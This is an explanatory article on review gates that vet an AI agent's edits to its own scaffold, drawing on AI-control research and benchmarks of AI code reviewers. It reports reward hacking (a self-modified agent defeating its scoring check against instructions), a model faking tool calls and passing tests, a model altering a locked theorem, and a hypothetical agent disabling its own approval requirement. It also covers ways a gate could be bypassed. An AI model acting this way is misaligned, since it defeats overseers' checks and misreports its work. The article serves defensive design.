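# Review of an AI agent's changes to its own code, by a trusted model or a person, before they take effect

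## What is being reviewed, and what makes a reviewer trusted?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next action. Some agents can also edit the software that runs them. Researchers build these agents so that they can improve without anyone training a new model. But an agent that can edit its own software can also break itself, or change in ways its operators don't want. One safeguard is a review gate, a step where a reviewer must approve a change before it takes effect. The reviewer may be a person, or a second language model that the operators trust more than the agent. Software teams have long had a colleague read each proposed change to ordinary code before it joins the shared program, and most of the evidence on what reviewers catch comes from that setting.

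### The model and the scaffold

The language model inside an agent is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text, using a very large number of parameters set by training. On its own it cannot open a file or recall yesterday's session. Those abilities come from the scaffold, which some researchers call the harness. The scaffold is everything around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and the control flow that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. In the agents they study, θ stays fixed and only Σ changes from one generation to the next.

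An edit to Σ changes behaviour because the scaffold supplies the model's input and acts on its output. A new line in a prompt alters the text that the model responds to at every step. A new tool turns some model output that previously had no effect into actions. Edits to the control loop also change behaviour. The scaffold in *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) normally ends a task only after the model has declared it finished twice in a row. If an edit reduced this to one declaration, the agent would lose its chance to reconsider. When Wu and colleagues let an agent rewrite only the part of the scaffold that filters terminal output, the average number of steps per task fell from 34.70 to 22.50, with the same model.

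Rules on AI self-improvement often depend only on whether the model has been retrained. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that audits should also follow changes to the scaffold, because freezing the model guarantees that performance will eventually reach a ceiling but not that behaviour will stay steady until then. The argument includes a hypothesis about how much an agent can improve by rewriting its scaffold, which the paper's data from 401 development sessions do not settle. The fall in step counts is an example of behaviour changing while the model stays the same, so that narrower claim does not depend on the hypothesis.

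A self-modification is a change that an agent writes to its own scaffold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) contrasts this with a related line of research in which one agent designs others. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a "meta-agent" writes new agents, which do not necessarily improve themselves. In SICA, a coding agent applies its file-editing tools to its own code. A reviewer might see the same diff (the lines that a change adds, removes or alters) in either case, but an accepted self-modification becomes part of the agent that writes the next change.

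### Offline search and live changes

An AI agent can modify itself in two settings. In offline search, candidate versions run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little damage, and people may later adopt one. In the live setting, an agent edits the code it is running on, so the new version soon works on real tasks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that roughly fits the live setting, Agent Symbolic Learning, which revises its prompts, tools and the connections between them and can continue to do so in deployment.

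In offline search, the obvious time for review is when a new version is about to be adopted, although by then the diff may contain many generations of changes. A reviewer of a live agent has to decide on each change before that change runs. A live agent also has less room for error, because a bad edit can leave it unable to make further edits, including the one that would repair the damage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

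The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an offline search. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

The search begins with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite whole files. Every new agent that still works goes into an archive, and each round starts by drawing a parent from that archive at random, with probability proportional to a weight:

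w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, and one working offspring halves that to 0.25. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents can still be chosen.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement as if for a software engineer. The parent implements the improvement in its own code, and the resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Children that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the strongest attempt 200 in total. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if its score is low. No reviewer has to approve a change. Zhang and colleagues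 monitored the changes and kept a full record of them, but the loop evaluated each one without human intervention.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The changes included a tool that replaces a chosen passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best.

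The models in these experiments are old by now, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current agents. The gap between two scaffolds around the same model is more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested both scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. It solved 19.0% of 200 tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. Not all of the improvement came from the agent getting better at editing itself, since the best result still reached 39.0% in a control run where the original agent wrote every modification.

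Many of the changes failed. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit a codebase. These failures did little harm because the agents were in a sandbox, and the search discarded the broken ones and went back to the archive. Zhang and colleagues also did a run without an archive, in which each working agent replaced its predecessor. This is closer to a live agent's situation, though the search still discarded agents that could no longer edit. In that run, the share that could still edit fell to 32.5%, and the best score was 23.0%.

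A different kind of failure appeared in a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues set the search to fix a fault in the model. The model sometimes wrote out what looked like a tool call and its result, including reports of passing tests, when it had called no tool. The researchers scored each variant with an automatic check, with a maximum score of 2.0. One variant scored 1.67 legitimately. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but by defeating the check, against an explicit instruction, without fixing the fault. They had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that such cases were more frequent when the code was visible.

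Anyone choosing by score would have adopted the wrong variant. Sakana AI co-developed the system, and its account for general readers, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, attributes the discovery of the problem to the traceable record of changes. That is a good argument for reading diffs, but it is only one case. The people who caught the variant had designed the check and knew what it was for, and they caught it after it had run. The case doesn't show how often a reader would miss such a change.

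### What the systems of 2026 do differently

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that produced its improvement proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too, by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one program. They then took modification procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and applied them to an agent that grades mathematics solutions. The median gain within 50 rounds was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with zero for the original procedure. Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for failing to produce answers in the required format. The design still creates a new difficulty for reviewers, because the effects of a change to the modification procedure appear only in later changes. Partly for safety, the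 agent in the main experiments could not change how it was scored or how parent agents were chosen. The paper also warns that systems of this kind could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

By contrast, Ren and colleagues chose which changes to keep without using benchmark scores. Their system, ELITE, writes several changes to the same parent agent and discards those that fail deterministic checks, which are tests run by ordinary code without any model judgment. The model then reads the surviving versions and rebuilds the compatible parts as one new agent. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took roughly nine times as long. Without the deterministic checks, ELITE's performance collapsed. At least in this setting, reading code can evidently replace a score for deciding which improvements to keep. However,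 the model was reading for overlap, conflict and unfinished work, and searching for harmful changes is a different task.

ModularRSI comes closest to a review gate. Each change must pass a static check, a diff review and a trial run on two tasks, and is undone if it fails any of them. The diff review checks for solutions tailored to particular tasks. When Wu and colleagues removed all three safeguards together, accuracy on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, fell from 52.43% to 48.31%, barely above the unmodified scaffold's 47.57%. With three attempts per task, that is 11 fewer successes in 267 attempts, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing diff review.

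All these results concern agents that changed themselves, so they are direct evidence of what a reviewer would have to check. They provide much less evidence about independent reviewers, because in both ELITE and ModularRSI the same model writes and reviews the code. That model is likely to miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing, and if it were trying to slip something through, its approval would provide no assurance.

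### Trust and capability

The author agent is the agent that proposes a change. A trusted model is one that its operators judge unlikely to deceive them, often because it is less capable than the author agent. The idea of having such a model check a stronger one comes from AI-control research, particularly Greenblatt and colleagues (2023). AI-control research studies how to use models safely even if they might work against their operators.

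Capability is what a model can do, while trust depends on what it would do, so a model of any ability may be honest or dishonest. Operators still have more reason to trust a weaker model as a reviewer, because they can get better evidence about it. To approve a harmful change deliberately, a model would have to recognise what the change does, write a convincing approval, and behave well whenever it might be under test. If it can't do these things when researchers openly ask it to, it is unlikely to manage them in secret, and operators can rely on that inability without knowing its aims. With a more capable model, operators have to judge whether it would deceive them. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it wouldn't, because a deceptive model that could recognise a test would behave well too.

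The argument has limits. Tests of inability can mislead if researchers fail to draw out everything a model can do. A weak model of unknown origin should not be trusted just because it is weak, since someone may have trained it to approve certain changes. Even a trusted model offers little protection if the author agent can rewrite its instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest one option for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is to make part of the system unmodifiable and able to evaluate and halt the rest. A trusted reviewer can also be wrong, and this becomes more likely as the author agent becomes more skilled than the reviewer.

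### Three kinds of bad change

How much a reviewer's trustworthiness matters depends on what the review is meant to stop. The most common problem is probably an honest mistake, such as an edit that leaves the agent unable to make further edits. In these cases nobody is trying to fool the reviewer, so skill matters most, and a capable reviewer of doubtful loyalty may do better than a trusted but weaker one. Running the code will expose many of these mistakes.

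Other changes raise the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, as the variant that defeated its check did. This can happen without any malicious intent if the search rewards a higher score. More testing with the same measure does not help, because these changes do well on it, so a reviewer has to know what the measure was for.

A trusted reviewer is essential when the author agent intends harm. Such an agent will make a harmful change look harmless, and a reviewer with the same aim would let it through. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, so for that system a trusted reviewer is a precaution against something its developers have not seen. A reviewer can seldom tell from a diff what the agent intended. A deleted safety check could be a mistake, a way to get a better score, or sabotage,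 and the reviewer can reject it without knowing which.

Two figures describe how well a reviewer performs: the detection rate, which is the share of faulty changes the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and the reviewer stops 8 of the faulty changes and 9 of the 90 sound ones. The detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 9 of the 17 stopped changes are sound. Neither figure means much alone, since a reviewer that stops every change has a perfect detection rate. A detection rate also applies only to the kind of fault it was measured on. A reviewer that finds 80% of honest mistakes may find far fewer faults that an author has deliberately disguised.

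## How does a proposed change become live code?

Operators build a review gate by running a program between the agent's workspace and the live copy of the scaffold. The program takes each proposed change through a fixed series of steps, each of which prevents a particular failure.

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. An online shop has a support agent that answers customers' emails. The agent can look up an order by its number and can issue small refunds. Many customers write in without an order number, so the agent proposes one diff with three parts:

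- an edit to its prompt, removing the instruction to ask for an order number before doing anything else;
- a new tool that finds a customer's orders from an email address;
- a changed retry loop, which is the code that runs when a tool call fails. The old loop passed the conversation to a member of staff after one failure, and the new one makes up to five attempts first.

The agent describes the change as "Help customers who don't have their order number." This description leaves out the retry loop, which contains a mistake. A refund request can time out after the payment has gone through, so five attempts could pay the customer five times.

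### Freezing the proposal and computing the diff

The gate first copies the proposal to a location the agent cannot write to and computes a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string calculated from the files' contents. In practice, any change to the files produces a different string. Without this step, the agent could keep editing during the review, and the version that goes live could differ from the one the reviewer read.

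*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind for an agent that edits the code it runs on. One deployment of the agent, called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. The gate fingerprints the diff before and after review, and aborts the change if the fingerprints differ.

The gate also works out the diff itself, by comparing the frozen proposal with the version now running, instead of relying on the agent's description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that coding agents write descriptions of their changes without human oversight and may mislead reviewers at scale, but *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that these descriptions generally match the code in meaning. Both papers concern ordinary code. A description can match most of a change and still omit the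 part that matters, as the support agent's does.

The diff also has to cover every file. The new tool is in a new file, and version-control software normally leaves new files out of its diffs until someone tells it to track them. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides on code review, recommends recording untracked files and uncommitted edits as well.

### Deterministic checks

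Ordinary code then tests the proposal before any model reads it. In ModularRSI, the self-improving system that Wu and colleagues built, this step checks that the changed code parses, its imports work, and each module still fits the interface the rest of the scaffold expects. For the support agent, it could also check that the tool named in the new prompt exists. These checks take little compute and catch many of the edits that would stop an agent from running.

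The gate can also run the new version in a sandbox on stored tasks, including tasks that the change was not meant to affect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that replayed stored cases to decide which of an agent's changes to its own behaviour should persist. Of 383 rejections based on replays, 211 (55%) were of changes that fixed the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. Testing only the original failure would have let all 211 through. Each round replayed at most two protected cases, so the replays probably missed other conflicts.

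The support agent's replay should therefore include customers who did give an order number. The replay would expose the refund mistake only if a stored conversation contained a refund that timed out. The tests must come from the running version of the scaffold, because an agent that supplies its own tests can weaken them in the same diff.

### What the reviewer should see

The trusted model now reads the diff. In the example, the diff shows that the loop will repeat any failed call, but that is not enough to establish the refund mistake. The code that issues refunds is in a file the agent did not change, and a reviewer has to open that file to learn that the payment service treats every request as a new refund. The reviewer therefore needs access to the whole repository, the collection of files that make up the scaffold. That access should be read-only, because any repairs the reviewer made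 would go live without review.

The reviewer also needs to know the stated purpose of the change, which makes it easier to spot edits that the purpose doesn't explain. Finding an order by email does not require a new retry loop, so the loop deserves a closer look. But the gate should not show the reviewer the agent's argument that the change is correct. According to the slides from UT Austin, a reviewer who sees the author's diagnosis will be anchored by it, while one who doesn't will start from the code. This is advice rather than an experimental result. A model reviewing the prompt edit may also obey the text it is supposed to assess.

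ModularRSI's diff-review prompt gives the model the diff, the stated intent and summaries of the task attempts that led to the change, but not the rewards those attempts earned. A reviewer who knows that a change raised the score has a reason to accept it without understanding it. The Darwin Gödel Machine variant that got full marks by defeating its check would have looked excellent to a reviewer who knew its score.

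The prompt tells the model to keep or reject the change and not to edit it. The decision depends on two questions:

- **Is the change effective?** The model must find a concrete causal link between the changed mechanism and a failure in the recorded attempts. If the change adds a new variant of a function, the model must also check that the scaffold could select that variant for similar tasks.
- **Is it overfitted?** The model must reject changes that contain task names, task-specific files or outputs, or constants tuned to one task.

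When the model rejects a change, it gives a one-sentence reason and labels the fault as being in the proposal or only in its implementation. If only the implementation is at fault, the model also writes a brief for fixing it.

Neither question is about whether a change could do harm. The support agent's retry loop could pass both, because it responds to real failures and isn't specific to one task. The reviewer isn't independent either, since the prompt describes the diff as "a change you just made". Wu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of this review on its own, because their test removed all three safeguards at once.

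Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, tried a different way of making a model's check of its own work more independent, in a system that reviews ordinary code. A model examines each changed file using a few tools that let it read up to 500 lines at a time, search the repository and view the diffs of other changed files. It then writes comments. The same model rereads those comments with access only to the diff and deletes any that the diff contradicts, but it cannot add new ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model rereading its work with the same information tends to confirm its earlier conclusions, and that giving it less information weakens this bias.

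Suppose this system reviewed the support agent's change. If its first reading produced the comment "this loop never stops", the system would delete that comment on the second reading, because the diff limits the loop to five attempts. It would keep a comment about duplicate refunds because nothing in the diff contradicts it, even though the system could not confirm it without seeing the refund code.

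Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 real pull requests, for which experts had verified 1,505 review comments. When the system used Claude Opus 4.6, about 34% of its comments matched an expert's, compared with about 7% for the review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same model. But the system found only 20% of the experts' comments, while Claude Code found 29%. This matters because a review gate has to catch faults as well as save people time by making fewer false complaints. Li and colleagues credit the second reading for the gain in precision, but they did not test the system without it.

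### Accept, refuse or refer

The reviewer can accept the change, refuse it or refer it to a person. In the support agent's case, the reviewer refuses the retry loop because of the duplicate refunds. The new tool has no obvious bug, but it gives the agent a new way into customers' records, so the reviewer refers that part to a person. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends human approval before activation for changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or the review requirements themselves. Since all three parts are in one diff, none of them goes live yet.

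The agent may dispute a refusal, and the two models could argue for a long time. The slides from UT Austin suggest limiting the number of rounds. If a serious objection remains after the last round, the exact point of disagreement goes to a person. Reaching the limit does not count as approval, because otherwise the agent could get any change through by persisting.

The gate must treat errors and timeouts as refusals. A reviewer can fail because its provider is down, the diff is too long, or the program that reads its answer can't parse it. If the gate treated these failures as approval, the changes that are hardest to review would be the most likely to go live without review. Wrongly refusing a change usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, because the old version of the agent keeps answering customers in the meantime.

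Two existing systems behave in ways that could let unreviewed changes through a gate. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of Joshi's own scaffold, which could store and display a model's reply as complete when the connection had closed without a finish signal. In a gate with this bug, a reviewer's answer that broke off after "Accept" could count as approval, even if the missing words were "only if refunds are excluded". OpenCodeReview skips any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. That is reasonable for a tool that advises programmers, but a gate has to block any change that includes a skipped file.

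If OpenCodeReview cannot parse the output of the second reading, it keeps every comment. Li and colleagues call this failing open, but it is also the cautious choice for a gate, because the comments are objections and discarding them could let the change through.

Ouroboros applies the same principle to a panel of reviewing models. If fewer models respond than the rules require, the gate cannot record a clean pass. Over Hope's deployment, 1,522 of its attempts to edit itself went to review, and the recent block rate was 63.5%. The gate was therefore stopping changes, but the block rate does not show how many of the blocked changes were faulty, so it is not a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Razzhigaev and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

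### Why an approval covers only one version

The support agent now corrects its retry loop so that it never repeats a refund. The corrected diff has a new fingerprint, so the gate starts again from the beginning. This happens even for a one-line correction, because the new line may be harmful or other lines may have changed too. If approvals carried over, an agent could get a safe version approved and then add unreviewed code.

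Software teams have the same problem with ordinary code. On GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, a team can choose to cancel an approval whenever someone later adds a code change to the pull request. GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends this setting to teams that worry about people adding unapproved content after approval. An approval also has to belong to one particular change. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub used to combine approvals across pull requests, which allowed merges into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

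An unchanged diff can need a new review, because its effect depends on the version to which the gate applies it. *AllPath* (2026) describes a self-revising trading agent whose developers nearly missed this. A tighter stop (a limit on losses) had taken effect while an older proposal was still waiting for approval. Approving that proposal would have silently restored the looser limit. An independent reviewer found the problem before the developers merged the code. An approval record should therefore include fingerprints of both the starting version and the proposal.

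The hardest cases involve dependencies. Suppose a person approves the corrected retry loop, and a developer then renames the refund tool. The loop's rule against repeating refunds depends on the old name, so the loop starts repeating them again even though nobody has edited it.

Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, have a precise solution to this problem in a different field, machine-checked mathematics. Lean is a program that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to judge whether the statement means what its author intended. ProofPatch stores that judgement with a fingerprint of the statement and everything the statement depends on:

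R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)})

Here d is the item under review, F(d) is the fingerprint of d's own content, D(d) is the set of items in the project that d depends on, and H is a hash function. Each dependency u contributes R(u), which covers whatever u depends on, so a change anywhere along the chain changes R(d). If d were the retry loop, renaming the refund tool would change R(d) and cancel the approval.

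Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of files from Lean's mathematics library, with an artificial approval on each of 12,898 theorems. ProofPatch sent 118 approvals back for review. For 78 of these, the text of the theorem's statement had not changed, so a text comparison of the statements would have missed them. Cancelling every approval in a changed file would have missed nothing, but it would have sent all 12,898 back. If ProofPatch uses Lean to check whether two versions are equivalent and the check times out, it treats them as different.

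Agent scaffolds are harder to handle this way because nothing lists which lines of code depend on a sentence in a prompt, whereas Lean tracks exactly which definitions a statement uses. The safe choice is to make each approval cover the whole scaffold, not just the changed files. Whenever a change goes live, it then cancels the approvals for other changes that aren't live yet, and the agent has to resubmit them. Ouroboros adds the review settings to the record of each change, including which models the agent uses and whether a reviewer examined the whole repository.

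### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

None of these steps helps if the agent can change the gate. An agent with write access to the reviewer's prompt could add an instruction to accept changes to the retry loop. If it could edit the policy, it could reclassify the new tool as routine, and if it could edit the merge rule, it could skip the review. It might do this without bad intentions, because loosening the gate may look like an improvement if refusals are slowing its work.

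*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Calling all three changes "self-improvement" would hide their differences. The last is the most serious for a review gate because the agent can then use the tool without approval.

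The gate should therefore run outside the agent's process, under an account that the agent cannot use, and read its rules from storage that the agent cannot write to. Joshi describes a model's reply as "a request, not a decision", because separate code decides whether to act on it. The same applies to a proposed self-modification. Joshi's scaffold passed its own check for keeping standing permissions out of the model's reach, but it passed only 11 of the 30 items on the full checklist. It failed 14, and 5 were not tested. Joshi alone did the scoring.

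Ordinary review tools often store their rules beside the code. OpenCodeReview lets a project keep its review criteria in the repository, and by default these replace the built-in criteria for the files they cover. This is convenient for a human team, but a self-modifying agent could rewrite the criteria in the same diff it submits for approval, so the gate would have to read them from a protected copy. The permissions of the agent's account also matter. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that authors cannot approve their own pull requests and that reviews by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, do not count towards required approvals. But administrators can merge without any approval, so an agent with an administrator's account could bypass the gate.

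Ouroboros protects the files that govern the agent against edits by its ordinary writing tools, and the owner chooses how strict the protection is. In one mode, the agent cannot edit its repository at all. In another, it can edit ordinary files but not the protected ones. In the most permissive mode, it can change even the protected files if the change passes review. This mode is weaker because a reviewer's mistake could damage the review process that later changes have to pass. The operator's emergency stop and spending limit are outside the agent's control in every mode.

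A prompt can also contain rules, but they work only if the model follows them. When ModularRSI combines separately evolved modules, its prompt instructs the agent not to modify the kernel and several other core files. A check in code could compare the diff with a list of those files and reject any change that modified one, whether or not the agent had read the instruction.

ProofPatch reports an experiment on this difference, again in mathematics. Che and colleagues altered the statements of 50 theorems, making most of them false, and locked the altered statements. They then asked a language model to prove them and told it which statements were locked. In 100 runs, the model usually declined, but it returned five files that broke the rules. One changed the locked statement, and four had a placeholder where the proof should have been. In another 100 runs, with a prompt that forbade giving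 up, the model returned eight files that broke the rules, and the gate refused all 13 files from the two sets of runs.

The difference between five and eight is too small to prove much about the prompts, and the experiment used only one model. The more useful result is that the model sometimes broke a rule it had been told about, and the gate stopped it each time. The gate could do this because ordinary code can check exactly whether a locked statement has changed. Code can check just as well whether the support agent has edited a protected file, but not whether the new prompt makes the agent careless with customers' data, so a trusted model or a person also needs to read the change.

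### Applying the change and undoing it

Once the retry loop is correct, a person has approved the new tool and every approval matches the current version, the gate installs the files it fingerprinted. It should install them from its own frozen copy, since the agent's workspace may have changed in the meantime. Afterwards it should check what is running. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* argues that detecting unauthorised changes requires comparing the record of changes with an independent observation of the agent's state. If someone altered a setting directly on the server, the change would appear in the observation but not in the record.

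The gate also keeps the previous version, because some faults will get through. Ouroboros can restore an earlier version that passed review without a new review, so a failure of the reviewing models cannot delay a repair. But restoring the support agent's old code would not recover duplicate refunds or make a customer's data private again. When a change has effects outside the scaffold, being able to undo it is a weak reason to review it less carefully.

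Undoing the latest change may not be enough. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a self-modifying system that saves a restore point with every edit and rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could previously solve. In one run, five edits of the same type passed this test while small harmful interactions built up between them. After a sixth, performance fell by 14.0%, although no single edit had failed the test. Operators therefore need to keep the approved baseline, the last version that someone assessed as a whole, and be able to return to it directly.

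## Which faults in code do AI reviewers find, and which appear only when the change is run?

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often AI reviewers notice bugs, using past code changes that turned out to contain one. The changes come from ordinary software projects, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that change their own code. The bugs were also accidental, and a reviewer may do worse when the author is hiding something.

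### Vulnerabilities in real changes

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could catch vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 past changes to nine widely used programs, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Seven of the changes failed to remove a vulnerability, and the rest introduced one.

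Some earlier benchmarks created faulty changes by undoing a later repair, which puts the fault at the centre of the diff. Yang and colleagues instead traced each repair back to the change that introduced the fault, and kept that change whole, including unrelated edits. In most cases they confirmed the trace by running an input that triggers the fault. The fault had to appear in the version with the change, but not in the version before it or the repaired version.

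Each agent received the diff, the author's short description of the change and a copy of the repository, with instructions to look for security failures. It could search files and run commands, but it had no web access, project history or hint about the flaw. An agent got credit only if one of its comments explained the actual fault, including what triggers it and which protection is missing or wrong. A comment that pointed to the right line but described a different problem did not count.

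Claude Opus 5.5 judged the comments against a description of the true fault. It was also one of the models under test, so it could have favoured its own reports. Yang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained any comments and differed on only seven of Opus 5.5's own reports.

| Model | Developer | Vulnerabilities found | Cost per review | Minutes per review |
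|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | OpenAI | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | OpenAI | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | OpenAI | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

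The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. More expensive reviews were not reliably better, since Opus 5.5 found almost as many vulnerabilities as GLM 5.3 for less than a tenth of the cost.

Adding reviewers helped up to a point. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 of the 265 vulnerabilities, but all eight models found only 242. If the models' misses were independent, fewer than one vulnerability should have escaped all eight, but 23 did. Some faults may be hard to find, or similar training may lead the models to miss the same ones. The judge may also have been too strict in some cases. People designing a gate with a panel of reviewers therefore can't assume that each new member will catch what the others missed.

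SecPRBench does not provide a false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues also had the agents review a repaired version of every change, and the judge never credited an agent with finding the original vulnerability there. That result was close to guaranteed, because credit required the vulnerability to be present. The repaired versions are more useful for measuring how often the agents report any problem at all. Opus 5.5 did so in 85% of them, and GPT-5.6 sol in 60%. Some of those problems may be real, since nobody checked the rest of each change. Still, a gate that blocked every change with a reported problem would block most of these repairs.

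### Why security tools helped one model and hurt another

Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models inside security-review scaffolds. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's share of vulnerabilities found from 55.8% to 47.5%, at about five times the cost. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's share from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, at about ten times the cost.

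The most likely explanation is that the tools changed how readily the models reported problems. In ordinary review, GPT-5.6 sol found 31 vulnerabilities that it missed inside Codex Security, and the plugin returned no comment on 21 of those. Yang and colleagues had set the plugin up to look only at the diff and directly supporting code, and to avoid long builds and tests. By contrast, Defending Code averaged 8.4 comments per review, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.5 alone. It found all ten concurrency faults, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. No ordinary reviewer found more than six.

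The extra comments make it harder to decide whether to refuse a change. Defending Code found six vulnerabilities that all eight ordinary reviewers had missed, but the reports that contained them had between 14 and 32 comments each, and someone would have to work out which comments justified a refusal. The comparison also doesn't show which part of each tool mattered, because the prompts and budgets differed as well.

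### Finding the file but missing the fault

In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the fault but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that curl frees when a connection closes. All eight agents commented on the file, and four of them said that curl never freed the memory, which is nearly the opposite of the actual fault.

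The second benchmark, CRBugBench, shows the same pattern across a wider range of bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to test whether software teams could let AI both write and review code with little human supervision. It contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects in five languages or language families, including Python and Java. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change joined the shared code, and in the other half, someone found it afterwards. Another 800 changes come from two private repositories at a large company.

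The agents in this test received the repository and the change, with its title and description, but nobody told them there was a bug. Three models judged by majority vote whether any of an agent's top five comments matched the known bug. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material available.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, at an average cost of $2.97. The average of its two rates was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Yang and colleagues also found that the six large models in the test opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

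The models performed up to 25.5% worse on the private repositories than on the open-source ones. The bug was visible in the diff in 22.8% of the private changes, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the performance gap. The models had also never seen the private code in training. The same may be true of an operator's own scaffold, although it is probably much smaller than the private repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files.

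### Large and mixed diffs

To find out what makes a bug hard to spot, Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that includes many characteristics of a code change. They reported each effect as an odds ratio, which is the number that multiplies the odds of finding a bug when one characteristic differs and the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it.

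When the number of changed lines, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by one standard deviation, the odds of finding a bug were multiplied by 0.591. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding a bug in a diff of typical size, which is odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. In the larger diff the odds fall to 2.33 × 0.591 ≈ 1.38, or a 58% chance. For diffs that mix more kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration, the odds ratio was 0.795. That alone would lower a 70% chance to 65%, and the two effects together would lower it to 52%.

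These are correlations, and large changes may contain subtler bugs as well as more text. In SecPRBench, the size of the diff was only weakly associated with whether agents found the vulnerability. The number of files a reviewer had to understand to explain the vulnerability mattered more. The agents found 69.6% of the vulnerabilities that involved one file and 38.5% of those that involved five or more, and the drop persisted among diffs of similar size.

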